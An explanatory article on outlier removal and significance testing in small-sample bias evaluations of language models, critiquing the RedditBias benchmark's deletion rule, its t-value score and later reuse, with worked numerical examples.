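# Outlier removal and significance testing in small-sample bias evaluations of language models

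## How paired texts yield a bias score and a p-value

Language models learn from large collections of human writing, which contains associations between social groups and traits. To test whether a model treats groups differently, researchers often give it two texts that differ only in the group they mention, score each response, and subtract one score from the other. They repeat this for anywhere from a dozen to tens of thousands of pairs, then run a significance test on the differences. When there are few pairs, the result can depend on two or three extreme differences, and therefore on whether the researchers removed them before testing.

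The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this design in a study published in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and varied only the names. White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) put language models in the employer's place and gave each one 24,024 pairs of applications.

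### Building and scoring a pair

A counterfactual pair consists of two texts that are identical except for the social group they mention. Researchers often generate pairs from a template, a sentence frame with slots for group terms, names or attributes. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote eleven templates that yielded 8,640 sentences. For example, the template "The conversation with ___ was ___" produces the pair "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and "The conversation with my dad was heartbreaking". Other studies swap a name inside a long document. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), models judged 60 résumés in Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names, so that a single unusual name could not determine the result.

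Paired texts must differ only in the group variable. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, requires versions that are "byte-identical except for the value" of that variable. An experiment in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) shows why. Models estimated salaries for matched résumés that differed both in a header signalling the applicant's gender and in some descriptive words. The descriptive words alone raised the estimates by 1.0–2.9% in every combination of model and recruiter role. When those words were identical, the male-associated header still added 1.2–1.5% in three of the four models under one of the two roles. Anyone who had compared only the full versions would have attributed the whole difference to the header, although part of it came from the descriptive words.

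Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a model encounters a social group only through particular words, so even a clean swap of one group for another changes the wording, and the model may react to the wording.

The score can be almost any number computed from the model's response. The benchmark RedditBias uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A text of four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If a group name with a probability of 1/1,024 replaces the third token and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 16. A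 single rare name can therefore produce a very large difference in scores, and the size of that difference depends heavily on how the model splits group terms into tokens. *AmchiBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about Goan communities that uses a close relative of perplexity, includes a check on the effect of this splitting.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad used sentiment instead, with each system rating the intensity of an emotion in the sentence from 0 to 1. In hiring studies, the model gives a rating, a salary or a decision. Gao and colleagues told their models to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen, and in *AgentFairBench* (2026) every call to a model returns both a yes/no action and a numerical score. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 turns a decision into a number.

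### From differences to a p-value

The paired difference is the score of one text in a pair minus the score of the other, always in the same order. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's bias as the expected value of this difference over a set of matched pairs. In one of its illustrations, the log-probability of "doctor" is −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", a paired difference of 0.05; for "nurse" the difference is −0.02. A difference of 0.05 makes "doctor" about 5% more likely after "he". Two pairs are weak evidence of bias, so a significance test is used to check whether the average difference over many pairs is further from zero than chance would explain.

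Suppose that a model rates eleven résumés on a ten-point scale, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and that the man's version comes out ahead by these amounts:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6

The differences add up to 3.9, so their mean is 3.9/11 = 0.355. The standard deviation, s, expresses how far a typical difference lies from that mean. To get it, subtract the mean from each difference, square the results and add them (0.227), divide by one less than the number of pairs (0.0227), and take the square root: 0.151. The standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of pairs. Here it is 0.151/√11 = 0.0455, and it estimates how much the mean would vary if the researchers drew a fresh set of eleven pairs again and again. The paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error:

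t = mean / (s/√n) = 0.355 / 0.0455 = 7.8

A paired t-test is mathematically the same as a one-sample t-test of whether the differences average zero (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*). It uses only the difference within each pair. Pairing helps because a strong résumé scores high under either name, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that strength. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 under each name and a correlation of 0.9 between names, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 1.41 if the scores were uncorrelated.

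How unusual a t of 7.8 is depends on the degrees of freedom, which for this test are n − 1. The example has 10 because the eleven deviations from the mean must sum to zero, so any ten determine the last. With fewer degrees of freedom, s is a less reliable estimate, and t must be larger to count as unusual. The usual threshold is 2.23 with 10 degrees of freedom and falls towards 1.96 as the number of pairs grows.

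*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the assumption of no average difference. For the eleven pairs, the p-value is about 0.000015. This is not the probability that the model is unbiased. A small p-value may also mean that some other assumption is false, and the paper includes among these the assumption that nobody chose the analysis for its result.

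Researchers usually call a result significant when p is at or below 0.05, a cut-off they should choose before seeing the data. The cut-off is also the test's intended false positive rate, so if no difference exists, the test should wrongly report one in 5% of repetitions. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. A 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus the threshold times the standard error, which in the example gives 0.25 to 0.46. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals constructed this way would contain the true mean, provided that the assumptions hold.

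Real evaluations can also use very small samples. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), a study of a model for clinical text, reports paired t-tests for individual words. For "confused" and Hispanic men, it gives t = 3.207 and p = 0.033. If that is the ordinary two-sided p-value, these values are consistent only with 4 degrees of freedom, or five paired differences. With a thousand differences, the same t would give a p-value of about 0.001.

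### What the test takes for granted

The p-value is trustworthy only if the pairs are independent, meaning that once the overall mean is known, one pair's difference does not help predict another's. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. Pairs built from one template fit this assumption badly because they are likely to share the quirks of its sentence frame. Twenty such pairs may have an effective sample size far below twenty, meaning that they carry only as much information as that smaller number of independent observations.

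The mean must also have a roughly normal sampling distribution, meaning that the means of many repeated sets of pairs would form a bell curve. With enough independent pairs, this happens almost regardless of how the individual differences are distributed, but with few it may not. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against relying on it below a few hundred data points. In the paper's simulations of right-or-wrong test scores, nominal 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Those intervals used the large-sample threshold of 1.96, but the t-test's threshold at 100 items is barely higher, so switching to it would not have helped much. The t-test's higher threshold for small samples compensates for uncertainty about s, but not for a lopsided distribution in which one pair in eleven supplies most of the mean.

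### Why t does not measure the size of a bias

Dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation, without the √n, gives the standardised difference, d_z. In the example it is 0.355/0.151 = 2.35. The t formula then becomes

t = d_z × √n

and the number of pairs stands in plain view. A standardised difference of 0.1 gives t = 1.0 with 100 pairs, with a p-value of about 0.32, and nobody would report a bias. The same 0.1 gives t = 3.2 with 1,000 pairs and a p-value of about 0.002. The model has not changed in between.

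The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues has enough pairs for even small gaps to be statistically significant. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes only to the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only to the Black-sounding name in 443, and treated the two names alike in the rest. Each paired difference is therefore 1, −1 or 0, and their mean is 0.021, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. These counts give a standard deviation of 0.24 and a d_z of only 0.09, yet t is about 13.7 if one treats all 24,024 pairs as independent. No later model in the audit significantly favoured White-sounding names, and most favoured Black-sounding ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a gap of 0.37 points was enough for p = 0.041, but the p-value does not show whether a gap of that size matters in hiring.

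Readers also need the mean difference in its original units, because d_z and t depend on how large that difference is relative to the spread, not on its absolute size. If all eleven differences in the example were divided by 100, the man's name would gain less than a hundredth of a point on average, but d_z and t would not change. Large differences can also be non-significant, as in the 2018 sentiment systems. Among the 46 submissions that predicted anger, the 12 without a significant gender difference had the largest score gaps, averaging 0.042 in pairs where the female sentence scored higher and 0.043 where the male one did. These gaps largely cancelled out. The corresponding averages were only 0.019 and 0.014 in the 21 submissions that gave significantly higher scores to female sentences.

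Even people with statistical training often confuse significance with importance. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 35% of 418 academic psychologists in Spain agreed that a significant result implies an important effect.

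### Three things that go by the name of outlier

An outlier is a paired difference that lies far from the others. Suppose we add a twelfth résumé to the example and its difference is 4.0. This could have happened in at least three ways.

A text pair may be faulty. Lu and colleagues warn that a program that swaps every gendered word will turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", and that "her" has to become "him" in some sentences and "his" in others. When a swap goes wrong, one text in the pair doesn't make sense, and the score difference has little to do with gender.

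Scoring errors can also produce a misleading number, even when the texts are fine. Gao and colleagues used a program that looked for the first "yes" or "no" in each answer. They counted answers with neither as failures and excluded them from the analysis. If a model had ignored the instruction to reply in one word and written "I have no concerns, so yes", the program would have recorded "no". A program that reads ratings can make the same kind of mistake by taking the 10 from "6 out of 10".

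The remaining possibility is that the model did rate the man's version four points higher. Such large differences do occur, though rarely. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under names from eight race and gender groups. Average length differed between groups by less than one token, and average sentiment by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The study was large enough for some of these differences to be statistically significant, but all were negligible. The variation associated with names appeared mostly in the evaluative sentence of each summary and in the extremes of the distribution, which may be the cases that matter to an applicant.

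All three appear as 4.0 in the column of differences. A rule that excludes pairs only by their distance from the mean, such as deleting every pair more than three standard deviations away, cannot distinguish a botched swap from a model that behaved badly once. Deleting the botched swap corrects the measurement, but deleting the genuine difference removes some of the bias that the evaluation was supposed to find. Telling them apart requires checking the texts and the raw answers, preferably before anyone knows the test result. A researcher with a small set of pairs has to decide which pairs may be deleted and how many are needed in the first place.

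## A benchmark that deletes outliers before its test: RedditBias

RedditBias, a benchmark for conversational language models, includes an exclusion rule in its scoring procedure. In *REDDITBIAS*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) built the benchmark from Reddit comments, tested one model for five types of bias, and then checked whether four debiasing methods removed the bias they found. Other teams have since reused the procedure, so choices made in 2021 about a handful of pairs may still affect results for much newer models.

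### From a Reddit comment to a t-value

For each type of bias, Barikeri and colleagues listed terms for a minoritised group and attributes that stereotypes attach to that group. They searched Reddit for comments containing a term from each list and kept those shorter than 150 characters. From each comment they also extracted a phrase made up of the group term and up to seven tokens on either side. Annotators marked which comments and phrases expressed a negative stereotype, and the bias score uses the phrases.

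RedditBias creates the second sentence of each counterfactual pair by replacing the group term according to a fixed list of substitutions and keeping the stereotypical attribute. For example, "Everyone knows jews are greedy" becomes "everyone knows christians are greedy".

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts the benchmark's origin in real conversation as a key strength. But real text also has faults that a template would avoid. One phrase in the annotation guidelines reads "statistically black people are responsible for of violent crime", apparently because automatic cleaning removed a percentage. Any model will assign this phrase high perplexity, whichever group it mentions. Some substitutions are also awkward. The list replaces "gays" with "straight", which produces phrases beginning "straight are", and "bisexuals" with "monosexuals", a word so rare that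 it will raise the perplexity of almost any sentence.

The model under test assigns a perplexity to both versions of each phrase. If either perplexity lies more than three standard deviations from the sample mean, the procedure drops the whole pair. Barikeri and colleagues remove outliers because they can make a significance test unreliable, citing a 2017 study of testosterone data by Pollet and van der Meij. A Student's t-test then compares the remaining perplexities of the two versions, and the t-value is the bias score. A negative score means that the model predicts the stereotypical phrases better, on average, than their counterparts.

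The team applied the procedure to the small version of DialoGPT, which has 117 million parameters and was trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges.

| Bias type | Groups compared | Phrases in test set | DialoGPT before debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion 1 | Jews and Christians | 238 | Significant, stereotypical |
| Religion 2 | Muslims and Christians | 236 | Significant, stereotypical |
| Race | Black and white people | 254 | Not significant, opposite direction |
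| Gender | Women and men | 253 | Not significant, stereotypical |
| Queerness | LGBTQ and straight people | 235 | Not significant, opposite direction |

Barikeri and colleagues suggest that religious stereotypes survived when DialoGPT's developers filtered offensive phrases out of the training data because they are subtler than racist or homophobic ones. That may be right, but the explanation takes the non-significant results for race and queerness as evidence that little of those biases remained. A non-significant test on about 250 pairs cannot establish that.

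### Why perplexity has a long right tail

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average negative log-probability, so adding 1 to that average multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7. Averages of 4, 5 and 6 give perplexities of about 55, 148 and 403, and the gap above the middle value is 2.7 times the gap below it. Even if the averages are spread symmetrically around their centre, the perplexities will bunch at the low end and have a long tail at the high end.

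Suppose the logarithms of a set of perplexities follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The perplexities themselves then have a mean of 204 and a standard deviation of 194, so a three-standard-deviation rule has limits of −376 and 785. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the rule deletes only texts with high perplexity. About 1.9% of the texts exceed 785, compared with the 0.13% that would exceed the upper limit if perplexity itself followed a bell curve.

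The rule also applies to the perplexities, not the difference between them. With these limits, it removes a pair scoring 800 and 805, although the model scores the two versions almost equally, but keeps a pair scoring 100 and 500, whose difference of −400 can outweigh dozens of ordinary pairs. Deleting texts with high perplexity will often also remove large differences, because two perplexities can differ greatly only if at least one is large, but it doesn't reliably protect the t-test from extreme differences.

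Taking logarithms before subtracting deals with the tail more directly, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the perplexities. *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation* (Holtermann, Lauscher and Ponzetto, 2022) adapted the RedditBias procedure to arguments from an online debating site. In one example from the paper, GPT-2 gave a perplexity of 218 to a sentence that called what is normal for gay people immoral, and 363 to the same sentence about straight people. The difference is −145 in perplexity and −0.51 in log perplexity. A pair with perplexities of 21.8 and 36.3 has the same log difference, but its raw difference is only −14.5, so it contributes a tenth as much to the mean of the raw differences.

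The tests on raw perplexities and on their logarithms can even show bias in opposite directions. For example, suppose three pairs each score 20 for the stereotypical phrase and 30 for its counterpart, and a fourth scores 400 and 300. The raw differences are −10, −10, −10 and 100, with a mean of 17.5, which indicates a preference against the stereotype. The differences in logarithms are −0.41, −0.41, −0.41 and 0.29, with a mean of −0.23, which indicates a preference for it. The results differ because the raw mean gives the most weight to the least predictable texts, while the logarithmic mean gives equal weight to equal ratios. The logarithmic mean seems closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model generally prefers the stereotype. However, taking logarithms doesn't remove the effect of rare words, so "monosexuals" still raises the score of any phrase that contains it.

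Some recent benchmarks avoid raw perplexity differences. *IndoBias* (2026), which covers Indonesian languages, reports how often the stereotypical sentence has the lower perplexity. Taking logarithms of the perplexities does not change that proportion, and an extreme pair counts no more than any other. One of the two metrics in *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses log-probabilities and also compares the groups on the opposite attribute, since a model may associate boys both with being good at maths and with being bad at it. RedditBias's main score compares sentences that differ only in the group, so it cannot detect that contradiction.

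### What the published results leave out

Barikeri and colleagues give the size of each test set but not the number of pairs that the rule deleted. The sizes suggest an estimate for three of the five bias types, which each have exactly 720 training phrases. A 60/40 split of 1,200 phrases would put 720 in training and hold out 480. Their development and test sets together contain 476, 471 and 469 phrases. If the team started from 1,200, the rule probably removed 4, 9 and 11 pairs, or 0.8% to 2.3% of the held-out phrases. The paper does not confirm this, and the pairs could be missing for another reason.

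Deleting even so few pairs can matter. In the bell-curve example above, the 1.9% of texts over the limit are enough to raise the standard deviation of the perplexities from 142 to 194. The paper contains no results with all the pairs kept, so readers can't tell whether something similar happened with RedditBias. The two religion findings may hold with or without the deletions, or one of them may depend on the rule.

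The paper also reports no effect sizes. It calls the t-value an "effect size", although t grows with the number of pairs, and shows t-values only as bars in a chart. If the test was paired, a set of 238 pairs reaches significance at a t of about 1.97, which corresponds to a standardised difference of only 0.13. A reader who knows only that DialoGPT's bias against Jews is significant cannot tell whether the difference is that small or several times larger.

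The RedditBias test sets are similar in size, so comparing t-values across bias types does little harm. The comparison is less safe in later work that uses the same score. Holtermann and colleagues started with 279 biased sentences about queer people and 465 about Muslims. A standardised difference that gives t = 2.0 with 279 pairs gives t = 2.6 with 465. If the final sets had those sizes, the model would appear more biased against Muslims only because there were more sentences about them.

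It is also unclear which mean the rule measures distance from. "The mean perplexity of the sample" could refer to each version's own perplexities or to both versions pooled. If RedditBias pooled them, the version with the higher perplexities would exceed the common limit more often. If the Christian versions have the rarer wording, the rule would then mostly delete pairs in which the Christian version had the higher perplexity, which count as evidence of a stereotype against the other group. If the other group's versions have the rarer wording, deletion would push the score towards a stereotype.

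It is unclear whether the 2021 t-values came from a paired or an independent t-test. Barikeri and colleagues describe a test between "two ordered sets of corresponding perplexity scores", which sounds paired. But Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) report in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that the published code offers both versions, and that they ran its main script with the independent one.

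The choice between a paired and an independent t-test can determine whether a result counts as bias. An independent test treats the two columns of perplexities as if they came from unrelated phrases. But the two versions of a phrase differ by only a word or so, so their perplexities are probably highly correlated, and a paired test uses that correlation to detect smaller differences. With a correlation of 0.9 and equal spread in both columns, the paired t is about 3.2 times as large as the independent t. An independent t of −1.0, too small to report as bias, becomes −3.2.

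### Test sets with the outliers already removed

The development and test files published with RedditBias have "reduced" in their names. To make them, the team first split the phrases into a training set and a held-out set. The script that computes the bias score then removed the outliers from the held-out set, and another script divided the rest into development and test sets. This order fits the totals above, in which the missing pairs disappear before the final split.

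A switch in the scoring script, REDUCE_SET, controls the deletion. A researcher turns it on for a full test set and should leave it off for a file that has already been reduced. Turning it on with a reduced file applies the rule twice. The second pass deletes more texts because removing the largest values in the first pass lowered the mean and the standard deviation. In the bell-curve example, the upper limit falls from 785 to about 613, and another 2% of the texts become outliers.

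The reduced files carry one model's exclusions over to later models. A perplexity-based deletion rule needs a model's perplexities, and the repository provides one reduced test set per bias type, not one per model. That model was most likely DialoGPT, the only one in the 2021 experiments. Anyone who uses these files to test a newer model therefore leaves out phrases that had unusually high perplexity under an older, much smaller model, even if their perplexity is ordinary under the new one. Phrases that are extreme only for the new model stay in.

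A fixed list ensures that all models' scores come from the same pairs. If each model had its own exclusions, part of the gap between two models' scores could come from the difference in pairs. However, it would be better to base the list on faults in the texts, which are the same for every model. The repository also contains the annotated phrases, so researchers can rebuild the full sets and see how much the deletions matter for their own model.

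### Significance as a test of debiasing

Barikeri and colleagues used the same score to evaluate four debiasing methods. Three add a penalty during further training. The first penalises unequal probabilities for paired group terms such as "muslim" and "christian". The second penalises unequal distances between those terms and stereotypical attributes in the model's internal representation. The third, hard debiasing, penalises any component of an attribute's representation along the direction that separates the groups. The fourth method, counterfactual augmentation, trains the model on the original phrases and copies with the group terms swapped.

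Hard debiasing and counterfactual augmentation made both religion scores non-significant, and the paper concludes that they removed the bias. The penalty on probabilities made only the score for Muslims and Christians non-significant, and the penalty on distances made only the score for Jews and Christians non-significant.

A change from significant to non-significant does not show that two models differ. Suppose the original model has a mean paired difference of −2.1 and the debiased model has a mean of −1.8, each with a standard error of 1.0. With 238 pairs, the p-values are 0.037 and 0.073. Debiasing would count as successful by the criterion of lost significance, but the mean has moved by only 0.3. Both models are tested on the same phrases, so their means are likely to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the change is 0.63 and its t-value is 0.47. A change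 of that size would be common even if debiasing had no effect.

To test the improvement itself, a researcher would use a paired t-test to compare each pair's difference under the original model with its difference under the debiased model. This needs only the data the team already had.

Significance can also disappear because the differences between pairs become more variable. With 238 pairs, a mean difference of −3 and a standard deviation of 15 give a t of −3.1. If debiasing doubles the standard deviation and leaves the mean alone, t shrinks to −1.5 and the bias appears to have gone. Something like this could have happened in the RedditBias experiments, where the penalty on probabilities drastically raised DialoGPT's perplexity on ordinary Reddit text. If every perplexity had risen by the same factor, t would not have changed, but training rarely has such a uniform effect. Without the means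 and standard deviations, nobody can tell whether the method narrowed the gap between Muslims and Christians or just made the differences more variable.

The results for the other three bias types suggest that the debiasing methods did change something. All four methods tended to push the score in the anti-stereotypical direction, in a few cases far enough to make it significant. Barikeri and colleagues took this as a warning to measure bias both before and after debiasing. It may also help explain the religion results, because a method that raises every score will move a significantly negative one through the non-significant range before it becomes positive.

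### Later results with the same score

Görge and colleagues used RedditBias on more recent models, Qwen 3 (0.6 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), to test whether fine-tuning a model on text with less gender bias makes it less biased. Earlier studies had often compared the fine-tuned model only with the original one. Görge and colleagues added a model fine-tuned on similar text that had not been debiased. They also tried two ways of debiasing the text. Both filtered out strong stereotypes and swapped gendered words, and the second added checks on grammar and context.

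| Model | Original | Ordinary text | Debiased text, simple swaps | Debiased text, checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −1.42 | −1.17 | −1.43 | −1.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.24 | −0.80 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on debiased text moved the t-value from −4.75 to −1.41 or −1.55, depending on the method. Fine-tuning on ordinary text moved it to −1.16, so there is no sign that debiasing contributed anything. Compared only with the original model, both methods would have met the 2021 criterion for success.

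It is also unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning made the model less biased. In another test, the team had each model complete sentences such as "The engineer is a" and measured how unevenly the completions referred to men and women. After ordinary fine-tuning, the imbalance for stereotypically female occupations fell from 0.21 to 0.10. For stereotypically male occupations, it barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, and still favoured men.

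Problems inherited from the original procedure make the t-values hard to interpret. The results table gives no p-values, number of pairs or count of deletions. At the usual threshold of about 1.96, only the original Llama 3.1 8B is significantly biased. Because the team used the independent test, the other scores may understate consistent differences within pairs. If the scores within pairs had a correlation of 0.9, the original Llama 3.2 1B's t-value of −1.24 would be −3.9 in a paired test. Görge and colleagues also describe −1.16 as better than −1.41, but they did not test the two fine-tuned models against each other, and a gap of 0.25 between t-values could easily be due to chance.

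They state that the score compares perplexities after removing outliers, but not whether they applied the rule to their own models' perplexities or relied on the reduced files. Llama 3.1 8B is far from the other models, so it would be useful to know whether a few pairs account for its −4.75. They do list relevant weaknesses of the benchmark: it is small, it has no neutral sentences for comparison, and awkward phrasing can raise perplexity for reasons unrelated to bias.

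The first version of COMPL-AI, a set of tests for checking language models against the European Union's AI Act, used RedditBias differently. According to *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a t-test determines whether a bias is present, and Cohen's d, a standardised difference, measures its extent. The reported score is 1 minus the average d across the attributes tested. Unlike t, d does not grow merely because the test set is larger.

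It has its own weaknesses, however. The description does not mention removing outliers, so a few extreme perplexities could enlarge the standard deviation. Since d is the mean divided by the standard deviation, this would give an erratic model a better score. The description also does not specify whether d keeps its sign. If it does, a bias of 0.3 against one group and 0.3 in favour of another average to zero, and the model receives a perfect 1. The renewed version of the suite, *COMPL-AI* by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, no longer includes RedditBias. Its section on absence of bias now lists the question-answering test BBQ and the text-completion test BOLD.

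## How deleting a few pairs reverses a paired t-test

An extreme paired difference shifts the mean, which is the numerator of t, but it also increases the standard deviation and therefore the standard error, which is the denominator. In a small sample, the larger standard error often matters more than the shift in the mean, so a single résumé on which the model strongly favours one group can make a significant bias non-significant until that résumé is deleted.

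### One extreme pair among twelve

Example A adds a twelfth résumé to the eleven whose differences averaged 0.355 in favour of the man's name (t = 7.8).

| Twelfth difference | Mean of all twelve | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| −1.0 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 8.6 | below 0.0001 |
| 2.0 | 0.49 | 3.4 | 0.006 |
| 4.0 | 0.66 | 2.1 | 0.055 |
| 5.0 | 0.74 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
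| 9.0 | 1.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 |

If the twelfth difference is +5.0, the differences for all twelve résumés favour the man and the mean doubles to 0.74. But the standard deviation rises from 0.15 to 1.35, so t falls to 1.9 and the result is no longer significant. If the twelfth difference is −4.0, it almost exactly cancels the other eleven, which add up to 3.9, and t is about 0.

A rule that deletes pairs more than three standard deviations from the mean removes either résumé, because the +5.0 lies 3.16 standard deviations above its sample's mean and the −4.0 lies 3.16 below its own. Either deletion restores t = 7.8 and p = 0.000015.

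Removing the −4.0 is more harmful than removing the +5.0. Removing the +5.0 keeps the direction of the bias the same, but halves its estimated size and makes the evidence look far stronger. Removing the −4.0 discards the only résumé on which the woman did better. The remaining eleven support the claim that this model usually gives the man's name a small advantage, but not a claim about the average over all résumés, because one case in twelve was large enough to cancel the average advantage.

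### Why t approaches 1

Suppose one paired difference, x, is so large that the other n − 1 can be treated as zero. The mean is then x/n. One pair deviates from it by x − x/n and each of the others by x/n, so the squared deviations add up to x²(n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of |x|/√n, and dividing that by √n gives a standard error of |x|/n. The t-statistic is the mean divided by the standard error, so it is 1 if x is positive and −1 if x is negative. These limits are the same for any number of pairs and any values of the other differences, and a t of 1 or −1 always has a two-sided p-value above 0.3.

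Derrick, Broad and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of an Extreme Observation in a Paired Samples Design*, derive the exact formula, which also covers moderate values of x. It can be written as

t = (S + x) / √(c + (x − m)²)

where S is the sum of the other differences, m is their mean and c depends on their spread. In example A, S is 3.9, m is 0.355 and c is 0.25. The value of t peaks when x is about 0.41, barely above the mean of the other pairs, and any larger difference reduces it. Significance at the 5% level is lost once x exceeds about 3.8 or falls below about −0.9. On a ten-point scale, the model could give the man's version a 10 and the woman's a 1, the worst discrimination the scale allows, and that résumé would count against a finding of bias.

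Derrick and colleagues use the term "extreme observation paradox" for the rise in the p-value as an extreme observation moves further in the direction of the overall effect. In their example of six pairs, five of the differences are 8, 10, 0, 3 and 6. The p-value is 0.012 when the sixth difference is 7, 0.043 when it is 21, 0.052 when it is 23, and 0.108 when it is 37.

They then simulated the effect for samples of 10, 15, 20 and 25. In each run they drew all but one of the differences from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, flipped the signs if the sample mean was negative, and moved the last difference from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.1. They repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of sample size and true mean (0 or 0.5).

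With a true mean of 0.5 and no extreme value, the t-test detected the difference in 29% of samples of 10 and 67% of samples of 25. As the last difference in the sample grew, detection became somewhat more frequent, then declined, most steeply in the smallest samples. With a large enough value on the opposite side, the test no longer detected the difference. When the true mean was 0, an extreme value on the same side as the rest eventually reduced the rate of significant results to well below 5%, and one on the opposite side reduced it to practically zero.

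In these simulations, one very extreme pair mostly hides a difference. This does not mean that outliers always make the t-test conservative. Derrick and colleagues used well-behaved data with a single outlier deliberately included, and they cite earlier work in which asymmetric contamination of the whole distribution produced too many significant results.

*An outlier in an independent samples design* suggests that the independent t-test, which some users of RedditBias run, may show the same paradox. The algebra supports this, because with two groups of equal size, t again approaches 1 as one score grows very large.

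How often deletion changes whether a result is significant depends on the data. Barikeri and colleagues cite a testosterone study, *To Remove or not to Remove* (Pollet and van der Meij, 2016), for their deletion rule. Pollet and van der Meij repeatedly drew samples from 433 measurements, split them into two arbitrary groups, and tested each split with and without the values beyond 2.5 or 3 standard deviations. Among the cases where at least one of the two tests was significant, 14% to 55% were significant in only one. In a design that measured each participant twice, the range was 7% to 28%. Testosterone has a long right tail, as perplexity does, and the disagreements arose even though the tests themselves used logarithms. But because the groups were arbitrary, the significant results were chance findings, many of them close to the threshold, and deletion would change the result less often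 if the effect were strong.

### Five changed decisions in a hundred

In example A the rule turns a non-significant result into a significant one, and in example B it does the reverse. In example B, a model decides whether to interview 100 applicants, each presented once under a man's name and once under a woman's. In 95 pairs the decision is the same, so the difference is 0. In the other five the model invites the applicant only under the man's name, so the difference is 1. The mean difference is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.219, and t = 2.28 with p = 0.025.

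Each of the five nonzero differences lies 0.95/0.219 = 4.3 standard deviations from the mean, so the three-standard-deviation rule deletes all of them. The remaining 95 differences are all zero, so the measured bias is zero. The t-value is undefined because the standard deviation is also zero.

The deletion removes only 5% of the data, and deleting five pairs at random would leave the result significant 98% of the time. The chance of randomly picking exactly these five is about one in 75 million. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) shows the same contrast on a larger scale in Chatbot Arena, a ranking of models by human votes. Randomly dropping 1% of the votes left the top model in place in 77% of trials, but dropping a well-chosen 0.00348% was enough to replace it. An exclusion rule based on distance is closer to the well-chosen deletion because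 it selects the values with the most influence on the mean.

Real decision data look much like example B. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two names differently in only 5.8% of pairs, and each of those pairs is more than four standard deviations from the mean. The full data give a t of 13.7, but a three-standard-deviation rule would have deleted all of those pairs and left only the ones in which the model treated both names equally.

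Other measures use only the pairs that the rule removes. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests models on requests that would shift power, computes bias as (b − c)/(b + c), where b is the number of prompts whose outcome changed in one direction and c is the number whose outcome changed in the other. In example B this is (5 − 0)/(5 + 0) = 1, the largest possible value, because all the changes went one way. The mean is only 0.05 because it also reflects how rare the changes were. After the deletion, the formula becomes 0/0, so the bias is undefined.

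Whether the five pairs are a real result or an error depends on what produced them. If the texts are sound, the program read the answers correctly and the model would repeat its decisions, then five women in a hundred lost an interview because of their names, and no statistical argument would justify treating that as an error. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, advise correcting or removing values that are clearly mistakes, but keeping those whose cause is unknown, even when they look wrong. Where the cause is only partly known, they suggest running the analysis both with and without the doubtful values.

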